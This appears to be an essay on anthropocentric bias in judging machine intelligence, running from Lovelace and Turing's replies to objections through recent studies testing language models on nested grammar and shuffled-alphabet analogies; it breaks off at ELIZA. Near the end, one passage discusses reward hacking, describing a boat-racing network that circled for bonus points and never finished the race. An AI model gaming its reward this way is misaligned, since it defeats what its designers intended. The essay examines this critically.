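# Anthropocentric bias in judging machine intelligence: why claims that machines lack intuition, creativity or understanding keep being revised

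## The first objections to thinking machines and Turing's replies

Anthropocentric bias in judging machine intelligence is the habit of measuring a machine by human standards without a reason for applying them, or of refusing to count an ability because it works differently from ours. Critics usually bring this charge against claims that machines cannot have a certain ability, made some years before a machine shows that ability or something close to it. The person who made the claim, or a successor, then withdraws it, narrows it, or replaces the ability with a different one.

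In the 1940s the mathematician Alan Turing thought chess was a good first test for machine intelligence. Gonçalves (2025) recounts in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that Turing's critics dismissed chess because it has fixed rules, and asked for mastery of language instead. Machines have since mastered language well enough to pass for people in conversation. Gonçalves asks who would have claimed, before that happened, that using language requires no intelligence.

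Whether such a revision is an evasion depends a good deal on the original claim. A later success refutes the claim that no machine will ever do something. It doesn't refute the claim that no machine does it yet, which was true when it was made, and it can't settle the claim that no machine will do it by a particular method until someone examines the method the machine used.

### Programs, neural networks and language models

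A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out in order. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gives the example of an instruction to add the number in storage position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and store the result in 4302. Other instructions are conditional, so the computer jumps to another instruction if a certain position holds zero and otherwise continues in order. Programming a computer this way requires knowing how to do the task. Turing's method was to ask a person how they do it and translate the answer into a table of instructions.

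Programmers build a neural network differently, by setting up many simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. They feed the network examples, measure how far its output is from the output they want, and use a fixed procedure to adjust every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds the network can do the task, though nobody has written rules for doing it. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It learns language from patterns of use, without a hand-written grammar. Neural networks still run as programs on digital computers, so an objection to programs as such applies to them too, although the people who first raised such objections were mostly thinking of instruction tables.

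Another distinction throughout the dispute is between judging a machine by its result (a sonnet or a chess move, say) and judging it by the process that produced the result. In *Can Machines Think?*, an early reply to Turing, the Manchester philosopher Mays argued firmly for judging by process. Mays argued that an engineer could build a machine that did intelligence tests faster than children do, and nobody would seriously call it intelligent: "What is important is not what it does, but how it does it". A man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin into the racing page has the right answer, but he has not exercised judgment. This is a process objection, the claim that a good result does not show an ability because it came about in the wrong way.

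Mays's example of the gambler who picks a Derby winner with a pin is a good one, but it proves less than he wanted. A lucky method fails when we repeat the trial, in this case at next year's Derby, so somebody who judges purely by results can catch it by asking for more results. The example doesn't address the more difficult case of a method that keeps working but is unlike ours.

### What Lovelace denied in 1843

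The most famous claim of the "machines cannot" type is older than any working computer. Charles Babbage designed but never completed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical calculator controlled by punched cards like those of the Jacquard loom. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published a description of it in French in 1842. Ada Lovelace translated this description into English the next year and added long notes.

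Lovelace opens Note G, the last of her *Notes by the Translator*, with a warning against exaggeration. People tend to overrate a new and remarkable thing at first, she observes, and then to undervalue it once it disappoints them. A much-quoted passage follows: "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything." She writes that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her account, the engine can work through mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate new truths, and its purpose is to make available what we already know.

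Lovelace's grammar suggests that she meant the Analytical Engine in particular, rather than all machines. She is describing one design to readers who might expect too much of it, and she doesn't generalise to other machines in the passage. In Note A she also suggests that if the laws of harmony could be put in a suitable form, the engine might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any length or complexity. So she cannot have been denying that it would produce things nobody had heard before. Presumably she would have credited the originality to whoever worked out the laws and the instructions.

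Still, there is some support for the broader reading of Lovelace's claim, that a machine can never originate anything. Her reason, that the engine does what we know how to order it to do, seems to apply to anything that works from instructions. Turing also pointed out that the Analytical Engine, given enough storage and speed, could imitate any other digital computer. If it could never originate anything however we programmed it, no digital computer could. But Lovelace had no such theorem, and Turing doubted that the argument had occurred to her or to Babbage. Her claim is best read as saying that a machine originates nothing when it executes a procedure a person planned in advance. Other people later added the claim that a machine never could.

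### Hartree, Jefferson and the disputes of the 1940s

Lovelace's remark hardened into a stronger objection largely in Britain after the war. The physicist Douglas Hartree disliked the newspapers' phrase "electronic brain", and in November 1946 he wrote to *The Times* that the new machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". The word "only" is not in Lovelace's sentence. Hartree reinforced the point in a 1949 book by quoting Lovelace, and was seemingly the first computer pioneer of the twentieth century to acknowledge her work, according to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024), a history of the disputes. In the same book, however, Hartree allowed that engineers might one day build equipment that would "think for itself", and called the question stimulating and exciting.

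In *The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949), a lecture to surgeons in London that June, the Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson refused to agree that machine equals brain until a machine could produce a poem or a piece of music "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than through a "chance fall of symbols". His examples were a sonnet and a concerto. The machine would also have to know that it had written the work. He said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, and that signalling such feelings artificially was "an easy contrivance".

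Jefferson makes several claims here. "Not until" sounds like a standard that a machine might one day meet, but "no mechanism could feel" means that none ever will. He also objects to the process, rejecting any sonnet, however good, that came from the chance fall of symbols. A machine that writes sonnets therefore meets only the part of his demand that he cared least about. In a 1960 postscript, Jefferson described the lecture more mildly as "a protest against jumping to conclusions", which is reasonable, but what he said in 1949 goes further.

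*The Times* reported the lecture, and Turing told the paper the next day that he did not think you could draw the line even at sonnets. He added that the comparison was perhaps a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

That October, the philosophy department at Manchester held a seminar on minds and machines. The surviving notes, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine* (Turing and others), record the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's claim that "a machine is fully specifiable, while a mind is not", which implies that a machine could never be a mind. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet, and that an outsider could not discover the program inside even quite a simple machine. The mathematician Max Newman thought logic could not settle the matter. He thought the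 disagreement rested on a belief that a machine could do nothing "radically new", and he wanted people to investigate that belief by experiment.

Polanyi also rejected chess as a test. He conceded that a machine could play a routine game, because one can write down the rules, and said the same of any art to the extent that its rules can be specified. According to Gonçalves, this is why Turing's next test involved conversation. In 1948 Turing had called learning languages the most impressive field for a machine, because it was the most human, but he had put it aside because it seemed to need sense organs and the ability to move about. Jefferson had argued in his lecture that speech separates humans from animals, so if Gonçalves is right, Turing let his opponents choose which ability to test.

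### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and proposed a game to replace it. In its original form, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he has the machine compete against a man, and most readers since have understood the test this way, as a machine trying to pass for a human being.

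Because the answers are typed, the interrogator can't judge by looks or voice, but may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines ("I never could write poetry"), and a request to add 34957 to 70764, which the witness answers after about thirty seconds with 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing seems to have included the error on purpose, since he says later in the paper that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

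He also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Programs of the year 2000 fell far short of this, and by Gonçalves's reckoning the project took more than seventy years. But because the date was a forecast about engineering, missing it does not show that the test is a bad one.

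Turing himself raised the objection that the odds in the game might be "weighted too heavily against the machine". A man who tried to pass for a computer would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Likewise, a machine that failed to pass for a man might still do something that deserves to be called thinking, even if it is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble us if some machine nevertheless plays the game well.

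That answer applies only to machines that pass. A machine that fails might be unable to think, or it might just think in its own way and be unable to hide the fact. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's 1950 paper for a 2004 edition, rightly concludes that passing is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, just as breathing unaided is sufficient for being alive but not necessary. The game therefore provides a criterion for thinking without defining it. Turing said as much in a radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think* (Turing, 1952), where he remarked that if pressed for a definition he could offer little beyond "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

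The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* argues that Turing's own claim escapes the charge that the test is chauvinistic because it recognises only minds that can chat with us. The charge does apply to anyone who takes a failed test as proof that a machine has no mind. Even a machine that passes has to behave oddly, for instance by hiding how good it is at arithmetic.

Critics who think it matters how a machine produces its answers also dispute that passing the test is sufficient for thinking. In 1956 the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine with a vast but finite table of every conversation that could occur in the time allowed. It passes by looking up each reply, yet does not seem to think. Copeland answers that no such table could fit in a real memory or be searched in a reasonable time, so the example refutes only a definition meant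 to hold in every possible world, which Turing had not offered. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but accepting it means conceding to the critics that we trust the test partly because we have ruled out certain processes on other grounds.

### Turing's replies to the objections

Turing took up nine objections in the 1950 paper, some of which can be covered briefly. One was that God gives souls only to people. Turing replied that an omnipotent God could give one to an elephant or a machine. Another was that people cannot be machines because no rulebook covers everything a person should do. He replied that laws could still govern people's behaviour without such a rulebook. He also took seriously an objection based on telepathy, which now seems dated, and proposed a telepathy-proof room. Others objected that the nervous system does not work in separate steps as a digital computer does.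 Turing answered that an interrogator could not tell the difference, but this does not address the view that the difference matters even if an interrogator cannot detect it. Another objection drew on Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems.

Four of the replies have lasted better, or at least people still use them.

#### "Heads in the sand"

Turing thought some of the opposition was hardly an argument at all. It held that the consequences of thinking machines would be "too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He suspected that intellectuals felt this most, because they prize thinking and base their belief in human superiority on it. Instead of refuting the objection, he wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. In a BBC talk the following year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) noted that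 speakers customarily offered "a grain of comfort" by claiming that no machine could ever imitate some human characteristic, such as writing good English or smoking a pipe. He declined to do so because he believed that "no such bounds can be set".

This is a plausible guess about why people want such claims to be true, but it does very little to answer the claims themselves. Someone who dreads thinking machines may still have a sound argument against them, and Hartree and Jefferson both gave arguments. Turing was not neutral either. His friend Robin Gandy remembered the 1950 paper as propaganda, and recalled Turing reading parts of it aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

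#### Lovelace and surprise

Turing gave several replies to Lovelace's objection, of unequal quality. He answered the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching. The question is fair, but casting doubt on human originality doesn't show that machines can be original.

Turing then took up what he considered a better version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", he wrote, and explained that this was mostly because he calculated hastily and carelessly and so guessed wrong about what they would do. This is the weakest point in his case. His surprise shows that he did not know what would happen, which is equally true of someone surprised by a burst pipe. Elsewhere in the paper he described a small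 program he had set up on the Manchester computer, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and defied anyone to predict its replies. No doubt nobody could, but that would not lead anyone to call the program original.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues pressed this point in 2001, calling Turing's response "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Turing by arguing that people originate something in nearly every conversation, because they produce new sentences that fit the circumstances. It adds that whether a computer can do this is an open question, which the imitation game tests rather well. This argument supports the game as a test, but I do not see that it supports Turing's appeal to surprise, since what counts in the example is that the sentences fit.

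Turing's deeper reply is that the objection rests on a false assumption, that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all its consequences. The assumption is useful, he says, but it leads people to think there is no merit in working out what follows from what they already know. Yet much of mathematics consists of working out such consequences. If a proof can be a discovery even though it follows from known axioms, then we cannot conclude that a machine discovered nothing just because its output follows from its program.

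In the 1951 talk, Turing returned to Lovelace's wording. He argued that a machine's ability to do "whatever" we know how to order does not mean it can do only that. It does what we order, but we need not understand what our orders will lead to, any more than a gardener needs to understand germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say "that the machine had originated something". He agreed with Lovelace about how people actually used computers but disagreed about how they could use them. He suggested a machine that would start with something simple, like a child's mind, and learn through a course of education. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

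That is a fair description of what happens when engineers train a neural network, and it is strong evidence against the "only". In 1950, however, it was still a hope. Turing admitted that he had taught one such child-machine a few things, but by methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. A teacher's ignorance, like an observer's surprise, also doesn't show that the machine is original. Anyone who credits it with originality still has to explain what made the result interesting and how much of it came from the lessons.

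#### The argument from consciousness

Turing replied that Jefferson's demand for felt emotion seemed to rule out any test based on behaviour. If we can be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, he argued, then we can be sure that another person thinks only by being that person. This is solipsism, the view that one can know of no mind but one's own. Turing noted that people usually avoid arguing over this by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He supposed that Jefferson would rather accept the imitation game than become a solipsist.

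Turing added an imaginary oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet beginning with Shakespeare's line about "a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", and the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Examiners use such questions to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. Turing thought that if a machine could keep this up, Jefferson would no longer call it an "easy contrivance".

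Mays found a flaw in this argument. Solipsism and the imitation game are not the only choices, because I can be directly aware of my own feelings and still have good indirect knowledge of yours. Jefferson's "because of" also makes a causal claim, that thoughts and feelings produce the poem. A machine's producing a poem does not show that feelings produced it, since a bank of relays or monkeys at typewriters might have done so. One can add that my indirect knowledge of other people rests on their having bodies and histories like mine as well as on their conversation, whereas with a machine the conversation is the only evidence.

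Still, Turing's examination is better than Mays allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Jefferson ran together several ideas, including self-consciousness and the role of desires and emotions in a mind. Questions about a sonnet do help show whether its writer understands the words and can defend choosing them, and monkeys would fail the examination at once. Good answers do not settle whether the writer felt anything. Turing himself wrote that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he denied that we must solve it before asking whether machines can play the game.

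#### The various disabilities

The last of these objections follows the pattern this report examines. People concede that machines may be made to do everything mentioned so far, but claim that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He remarked that people usually offer no support for these claims.

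Turing thought these objections came from induction on a bad sample. A man sees thousands of machines in his life, all of them ugly, each made for one narrow job and useless for anything slightly different, and he concludes that machines are like that by nature. In the same way, English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Turing argued that many of the limits came from small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare. In his view, the complaint that machines lack diversity of behaviour was just a complaint that they lack storage.

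This seems to me the strongest of the replies, and the history of several items on the list supports it. But it shows only that people had poor grounds for saying "never", not that machines would succeed, and Turing granted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". Mays fairly objected that a thing may be logically possible but impossible in practice; for example, there is no logical reason why elephants should not have wings. More storage was not enough either, because somebody had to find a way to use it.

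Some of the disabilities also raise the question of why they should matter, which induction does not address. Turing thought it would be idiotic to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream. The inability mattered to him only because it might hinder friendship between people and machines. An intelligent creature from another planet might not enjoy them either, and we would hardly think it stupid for that reason.

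Turing suspected that many of these objections were the argument from consciousness in disguise. He wrote that describing a method by which a machine could do one of the things on the list would make little impression, because people would think the method "really rather base". He had already suggested in 1948 that how intelligent a thing seems depends partly on the observer. Turing also knew that some methods really are base. He took Jefferson's phrase "easy contrivance" to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, which the machine switches on from time to time, and he did not defend the recording.

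## What anthropocentric bias is and how it differs from anthropomorphism

We need a more exact account of anthropocentric bias to tell prejudiced dismissals of a machine's method from fair ones, such as dismissing a recorded sonnet.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define anthropocentric bias as either holding language models to human standards without justification or refusing to recognise an unfamiliar kind of competence. Anthropomorphic bias is the opposite error, attributing human qualities to a model without justification. Because both definitions depend on whether a judgment is justified, it is not biased merely to compare a machine with a person or to conclude that the machine does worse. For example, someone who finds that a translation program garbles Finnish is justified in saying so.

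### Forms of the bias

The bias can enter through the definition of an ability. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner uses the term "semantic anthropocentrism" for tying an ability to the distinctively human way of showing it, with no good theoretical reason. For example, assuming that only animals that navigate by sight can have a mental map rules out bats, which might build one from echoes. Defining a trait in human terms is not always wrong, because some traits may be uniquely human. Buckner thinks that, among animals, probably only humans have recursive grammar, in which phrases nest inside phrases of the same kind.

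Buckner distrusts critics who ask for "real" or "genuine" learning, because they can make the standard stricter whenever a machine meets it. His example is a 2018 paper in which Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argued that neural networks do not really learn, because a real learner can demonstrate what it has learnt from formal definitions, as a mathematics student can. Buckner replies that children do not really learn to walk, talk or recognise objects by that standard.

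Anthropofabulation combines a human-centred definition with a flattering picture of people. Buckner coined the word in 2013 for comparisons between humans and other animals. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) describes experiments that compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger behind Plexiglas. Researchers overlooked the difference because they assumed that human performance doesn't depend on such comforts. Buckner considers anthropofabulation always a mistake, and he must be right, since it includes a false belief about what people can do.

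Millière and Rathkopf add two forms of anthropocentric bias. Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a model which fails a test of some ability must lack that ability. It ignores auxiliary factors, which are things other than the ability being tested that lower the score. Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a model's method cannot be general if it differs substantially from ours, however well the model performs. Suppose a network learns to add any two numbers by a different procedure from the one children learn at school. Millière and Rathkopf would call the network competent at addition, but not a table of memorised sums, which cannot answer any sum it does not contain.

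A process objection is fair, rather than mechanistic chauvinism, if the critic can point to something the method will get wrong. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, the linguist Lappin (2026) reviews models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They score well on test sentences that resemble their training examples, but their scores fall quickly on other kinds. Lappin concludes that they rely on powerful pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. One may dispute the conclusion, but it rests on a failure to generalise, which would count equally against a person.

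### Performance and competence

The idea of an auxiliary factor depends on the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They avoid the more usual definition of competence as inner knowledge, so that people can discuss a machine's competence without first settling whether it knows anything.

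Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student can pass an exam by cheating, or fail it from nerves despite knowing the subject. Psychologists allow for both when they test people. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers testing language models discount successes but treat failures as evidence of missing competence. They suspect that these researchers are motivated by a reasonable wish to resist anthropomorphism.

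The phrase "under ideal conditions" is risky because, with enough ingenuity, one can blame any failure on the conditions, and then no failure would count against an ability. Millière and Rathkopf therefore require that the suspected factor actually lower the score and be conceptually independent of the ability under test. They also ask whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from some other part. An experimenter can often test a suspected factor by changing it while keeping the rest of the task the same.

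Even then it can be hard to tell whether a change removed an obstacle or supplied the missing ability. A calculator removes an obstacle in a physics examination, but in an arithmetic examination it supplies the ability being tested. The answer depends on which ability the examiner wanted to measure, and people who disagree about a machine's result often haven't agreed on which one that is.

Time to compute is a fairly clear case. Many models do better if they can write out intermediate steps before answering. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct.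 The extra repetitions added no new information about jars, so the early failure was poor evidence that the model could not solve the problem. The failure does show that the model could not solve it quickly, which may be what a user cares about.

### Nested grammar

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "holds" must agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". One subject-verb pair sits inside the other. Many linguists regard the ability to handle such nesting as central to human language.

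Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four versions of GPT-2, an early language model built on the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. At each verb, they checked whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The models were close to perfect on the inner verb ("holds") in short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red". Lakretz and colleagues then added a three-word phrase, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". When the three nouns were plural, singular and plural in turn ("keys", "man", "cabinets"), every model chose the wrong form of the inner verb more often than not.

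People had done better than chance on such sentences, and Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the results showed "Transformers' shortcoming when it comes to recursive, structure-based, processing". They were describing a limit of one kind of network, not claiming that machines could never do such processing.

The human results came from an earlier experiment by Lakretz and others, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Sixty-one psychology students in Milan read Italian sentences one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. Each student read 540 sentences over two sessions. Each session began with 40 practice sentences, and after every sentence the student saw on screen whether the answer was right. The GPT-2 models got no instructions, practice or feedback. They were also tested in English, and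 had to predict a verb rather than spot an error.

The researcher Andrew Lampinen tried to make the comparison with people fairer by putting a few example sentences in front of each question. He tested two sizes of a later model, Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). With two examples, according to Lappin's summary, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on some of the more complex sentences. The larger model did better than people on almost all of the nested structures. With eight examples, both models improved significantly. Lampinen pointed out that two examples contain less information than the human subjects had received.

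So the claim that people can handle these sentences and Transformers can't did not hold up. It is less clear how much of the reversal is due to the prompts, because even the smaller Chinchilla is several times the size of the largest GPT-2. But the same models did better with eight examples than with two, which suggests that the prompt matters. The students also had training, with 80 practice sentences and hundreds of corrections, and nobody concluded that they learned Italian grammar during the experiment. A critic might object that the examples taught the models to do the task, but the same objection would then apply to the students.

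People also make many mistakes on nested sentences, and linguists have long attributed these to limited memory rather than poor grammar. Anyone who excuses the human errors on these grounds has already accepted the idea of an auxiliary factor. Lappin cites a similar explanation for the machines' advantage, that a language model keeps a large amount of text available at once while a person has to hold it in mind.

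### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

In a more controlled experiment, Hu and Frank (2024, *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*) compared two ways of testing the same model. They borrowed the idea from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a test because she didn't understand the question.

Hu and Frank tested grammar with pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one method, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatically correct and had it answer 1 or 2. They asked twice, swapping the order of the sentences, in case the model tended to give the same number regardless of order. In the other method, they asked no question and checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. They used both methods on 13 freely available models from five families, ranging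 from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Reading the probabilities generally gave better scores than asking the models. Two families, Pythia and OLMo, did little better than chance when asked, although their probabilities often favoured the grammatical sentence. The gap between the methods tended to shrink as models got larger, as one would expect if small models struggle with the question rather than the grammar. For grammar, this trend was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the gap changed little with size within the Pythia and OLMo families. The trend was clearer for predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005).

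Hu and Frank also compared having models write an answer with having them choose one from a list. The list usually helped small models more than large ones on number puzzles, but its benefit showed no significant trend with model size on trick problems. In one trick problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people say $3. Larger models strongly preferred the intuitive wrong answer on these problems. They seem to fail at the task itself, even when they can choose from a list.

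Hu and Frank argue that reading a model's probabilities is a purer test of grammar than asking it questions, and not a more lenient one, even though these models learnt to predict text. A child can tell a well-formed sentence from a bad one before she can answer questions about grammar. Their argument works if the ability in question is sensitivity to grammar. But if a school wants a program that can mark essays and explain the errors, answering questions is part of the job, and the lower score on questions is the relevant one. Hu and Frank also used models with no extra training in following instructions, so the size of the gap they found is weak evidence about current chatbots.

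### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

The third and least settled dispute concerns puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised to study analogy. For example, if *abcd* becomes *abce*, what does *ijkl* become? Most people say *ijkm*. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave a large set of such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most types of puzzle.

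The alphabet is so common in text that a model might solve these puzzles by drawing on similar ones in its training data. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore invented a new alphabet order and sometimes made the rule skip a letter, and GPT-3 did worse. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with 263 people and three GPT models. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, or replaced letters with other symbols, and always printed the new alphabet above the puzzle. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed high while the models' fell sharply. On harder ones, both did badly with or without the changes.

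Lewis and Mitchell concluded that "these models often lack the robustness of zero-shot human analogy-making", where "zero-shot" means without worked examples. Their claim is about the models of the time and is closer to "not yet" than to "never". They deliberately left out models trained to reason and prompts that ask for intermediate steps.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled puzzles also test counting. The shuffled alphabet began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. If the rule is to move the last letter on by two places, *xylk* becomes *xylb* and *tnjr* becomes *tnja*. Solving this requires working out positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models were bad at. GPT-4 on its own did significantly worse than people. When Webb and colleagues let it write and run small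 programs, it used them to look up the positions and scored about as well as people did.

Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb. They note that people also have to keep track of places in the list, but can do so by glancing back at it. In their view, the program is like the calculator in the physics examination, because it finds where the letters are but GPT-4 still has to discover the rule. GPT-4's mistakes support this a little, because 46 per cent of them followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39 per cent of the human mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

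However, the experiment changed two things at once. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without programs to give only the answer, while the version with programs could write out its reasoning at length, and usually did. The improvement may therefore come from the counting, the room to reason, or both, though either would be an auxiliary factor. The version with programs also attempted only 60 puzzles of each kind, too few to rule out a modest difference from people. And Lewis and Mitchell had found that their models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, which makes a general difficulty with finding a letter's place less plausible, at least for rules that move one step.

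Later work hasn't settled what went wrong in the older models. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one version of Llama, Meta's open model, became less accurate the more the alphabet was shuffled. Both sides can explain that, because a lightly shuffled alphabet requires less counting and also looks more like the training text. A review, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), takes Lewis and Mitchell's results to suggest a weakness in abstraction and does not attribute them to counting.

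This weakness has nearly disappeared in the best current models. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 of the shuffled puzzles each. GPT-5.4 got 99.17 per cent right with one-step rules and 97.33 per cent with two-step rules, where people in Webb's study had scored 51.5 per cent. When Long and colleagues set it to reason less before answering, its one-step score fell to 89.33 per cent, which fits the view that time to compute matters. But another recent model, GLM-5.3, scored only 58.67 per cent with one-step rules and 29.50 per cent with two-step rules. Long and colleagues also used a single shuffled alphabet from the earlier studies, which has been public for years and so may no longer test reasoning about something new.

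### Buckner's answers to four complaints

Buckner argued that four common complaints about neural networks involve anthropofabulation. He set out to show that these complaints fail to prove that networks think differently from us, not to prove that networks think as we do.

Critics complain that neural networks need far too many examples. A standard collection for training image recognition has 14 million labelled pictures, while a child seems to learn to recognise a new toy from one encounter. Buckner replies that this undercounts the child's examples. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with a toy supplies 6,000 to 7,200 views, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. He estimates that a fair count would be in the tens of thousands.

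This is a useful correction for vision, although thousands of views of one toy are much less varied than thousands of pictures of different toys. It doesn't apply to language, which Buckner sets aside. Lakretz's study of Italian students cites an estimate that a child hears fewer than 30 million words in its first three years. Llama 2, one of the models Hu and Frank tested, learnt from 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 60,000 times as many. Dreaming could not plausibly make up the difference. So the complaint is still fair as a point about how efficiently language models learn, but it doesn't show what they can or cannot do once they have learnt.

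Some critics also point to the brittleness of neural networks. Researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network that had classified it as a panda then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. The critics concluded that networks had never learnt what a panda is. Buckner cites experiments in which networks trained only on images altered in this way classified ordinary photographs well. The features they learnt from the altered images must therefore carry real information about ordinary photographs, and people may just be unable to see them. He adds that people can often guess which label a network gave to a meaningless-looking image if they have to choose from a list.

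Buckner's evidence undermines the conclusion that the network is a fraud. But the photograph still shows a panda, and a network meant to name the animal has named it wrongly. The guessing experiment used meaningless images, not the panda photograph, in which people see nothing that would help them guess the network's answer. Buckner accepts that such images remain a security threat.

When critics complain that nobody can see why a network decides as it does, he answers that human decisions are opaque too. Surgeons sometimes treat epilepsy by cutting the connection between the halves of a patient's brain. An experimenter can then show the instruction "walk" to only the right half, and the patient gets up. The half that talks never saw the instruction, so when asked why, the patient may make up a reason, such as wanting a Coke. In other experiments, ordinary people choose one item, receive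 a different one by sleight of hand, and readily explain why they preferred it.

These cases show that a fluent explanation can be false, though not that people are usually wrong about their reasons, since the experimenters had to arrange unusual conditions to expose the errors. This is enough to defeat the argument that networks differ fundamentally from us because they are opaque. It doesn't settle whether we should let an opaque network decide on a loan or a diagnosis, and Buckner grants that we may have good reason to demand more of machines than of people.

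The last complaint is about reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing what its designers wanted. A network that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game learnt to steer in tight circles and pick up bonus points instead of finishing the race. Buckner compares the network to players of *Fallout 4* who built and dismantled statues of a baseball player for twelve hours because each one earned a little experience, and nobody says that those players misunderstood the game.

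This comparison is the least convincing of the four. We credit the players with understanding the game because they can say what it is about and can play it properly if they like. The boat network gave no such evidence, and its reward contained nothing about what a race is for. Similar behaviour can come from different competences, as with the cheat and the honest student. Buckner's example shows that hacking a reward is compatible with understanding the task, which is all he strictly needs, but it gives no reason to think that the network understood anything.

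### The ELIZA effect

Anthropomorphism, the opposite error, has an older and better-known history. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA, whose most famous version imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, changed words such as "my" to "your", and put the rest of the sentence into a ready-made reply. If a user typed "I am unhappy", the program might reply with a question about how long she had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it prompted her to go on.

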